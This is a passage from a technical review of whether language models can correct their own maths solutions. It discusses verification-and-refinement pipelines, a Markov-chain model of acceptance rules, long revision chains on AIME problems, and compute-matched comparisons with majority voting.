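The low starting rates are stronger evidence of entrenchment than the later rise is of a cure. The model had recently solved each of these problems in at least a third of its fresh attempts. If it had ignored the wrong solution and started again, it should have been right about a third of the time or more, but the larger model was right only 15% of the time. A sample of 12 attempts overstates the success rate on some problems, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. Seeing the wrong solution may have made the model stick to it, or the required format of an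 analysis followed by a solution may have interfered with its reasoning. Li and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by using the same format without showing the wrong solution.

On five sets of maths problems, ScRPO raised the larger model's average accuracy from 74.6% to 77.8%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 76.4%. Prompting the original model to check itself left the average at 74.6%.

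### Pipelines that accept an answer

In a well-known success of self-review, Huang and Yang (2025) got Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each to solve five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or extra training (*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*).

In their pipeline, the model writes a proof and improves it once. The same model then grades the proof step by step, listing critical errors and gaps in the justification. It can review this list and delete unfounded complaints before revising the proof. The cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks or the pipeline stops without an accepted proof.

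Huang and Yang compare their result, which works out at 83%, with scores of 21% to 38% from a test in which each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best. The comparison is unequal because they ran the pipeline several times to get a correct solution and do not report the total compute used. Some of the gain also came from giving the model more thinking tokens. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 on the first draft, so the next pass let it continue an unfinished solution as well as correct mistakes.

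Requiring five passes makes it harder for a flawed proof to be accepted. If the checks are independent and each has a 50% chance of passing the proof, the chance that it passes all five is 3%. If each check has a 90% chance of passing it, that rises to 59%. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, five may be hardly better than one. Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which probably made the checks more alike.

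Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, analysed a simplified version of this pipeline as a Markov chain with four states. The solution is right or wrong, and the process is either still running or has ended by accepting it. Let α be the chance that one check passes a wrong solution and β the chance that it passes a right one. Let u be the chance that a revision makes a wrong solution right, and v the chance that it keeps a right solution right. A run that starts with a wrong solution then ends with a right one with probability

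P = (1 − α⁵)β⁵u / [α⁵ − (1 − β⁵)α⁵v + (1 − α⁵)β⁵u].

Suppose β is 0.95, u is 0.1 and v is 0.8. If α is 0.5, P is 75%. If α is 0.8, P falls to 16%, though a run that starts with a correct solution still ends with one 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that P can't exceed 50% if α⁵ is at least as large as u.

In this example, the final answer depends largely on the first, even though revision can both fix and spoil answers. In the two-state theory, such a trap required rates at or near zero, but here the acceptance rule creates it.

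### Loops that keep going

Liu and colleagues removed the acceptance rule, so the model checks and revises its solution for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the result of each check. They ran 64 of these chains in parallel for each problem and took the most common answer from the last ten rounds. As in the two-state theory, the long-run share of right answers on a problem is c/(c + γ). The right answer can win with much less than half the votes because the wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

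They tested this on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. For nine of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, the most common of 128 fresh answers was wrong. The long chains solved five of these nine, and Huang and Yang's pipeline solved two with the same model. On these problems, giving up after ten failed checks in a row hurt the pipeline more than accepting wrong answers did.

| AIME problem | Right in fresh attempts | Right after long revision |
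|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18% | 80% |
| Circles in a triangle | 6% | 65% |
| Sequence of fractions | 8% | 40% |
| Regions of a disk | 8% | 20% |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0% | 25% |
| Minimum of a function | 4% | 6% |
| Three other problems | Under 1% | Under 1% |

In the first two rows, the model went from mostly wrong to mostly right without outside information, which is strong evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work. In the last row, about 80 rounds of revision made no difference, so the correction rate must have been close to zero.

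In one chain on the pentagon problem, the model claimed that the smallest possible sum of distances was 38 + 21√3, or about 74.4. It then checked another point, got 70.07 and correctly rejected the claim, even though 70.07 was also wrong, being below the true minimum of 38 + 19√3, or about 70.9. The model then gave the right answer, but with an argument that contradicted itself.

### Fresh attempts at equal cost

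A model that answers, reviews and revises makes three calls. It could instead use those calls to answer three times from scratch and take a majority vote. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and all wrong answers are the same, the vote is right about 65% of the time. A review that raises accuracy from 60% to 64% would then be slightly less accurate than the vote. A gain over the first answer therefore isn't enough to show that reflection is a better use of the extra calls.

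If an experiment uses an answer key to stop at the first right answer, the fresh attempts that serve as its control need the same key. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would then succeed within ten attempts 89% of the time. The study of structured reasoning reports runs with an answer key beside a vote of ten answers without one, so the two results are not comparable.

Liu and colleagues' chains also used far more computation. With two calls per round, 64 chains of 80 rounds take about 10,300 calls, compared with 128 for the fresh attempts. But more fresh votes would probably not have matched the chains' results. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a majority vote of three attempts is right only 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. On the nine hard problems, extra votes would mostly have confirmed the model's most common wrong answer.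 Other uses of the same computation, such as having the model compare its different answers, might have done better.

Kumar and colleagues directly compared revision with fresh attempts in the model trained with SCoRe, using nearly equal compute. Both methods generated 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 fresh answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Revision therefore helped more than additional fresh attempts, at least for a model trained to revise.

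For models without such training, the study of structured reasoning has enough figures for a rough comparison. The table compares a vote of ten fresh answers with the full self-correction method, which used no answer key and gave the model its own criticism for the next attempt. The token counts assume that the voted answers were about as long as the first answers.

| Model | Vote of ten: gain | Vote of ten: tokens | Self-correction: gain | Self-correction: tokens |
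|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-70B | 5.7 points | 9,100 | 3.9 points | 6,800 |
| Qwen-32B | 5.6 points | 5,500 | 3.7 points | 5,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.0 points | 5,300 | 22.2 points | 11,400 |

For Qwen-32B, where the two methods are closest in token use, voting did slightly better than self-correction, though the difference is only ten questions in 540 and could be due to chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, self-correction gained more than four times as much as voting while using about twice as many tokens.

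GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, but the researchers had it write its solutions without hidden reasoning so that every step was visible. About 94% of the extra tokens went to verification, and this may have been the first time the model could work through the problem at length. Finding and deleting the faulty step can't explain most of the gain, because Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, did nearly as well. A fairer control would be one fresh attempt with hidden reasoning and a budget of about 11,000 tokens.
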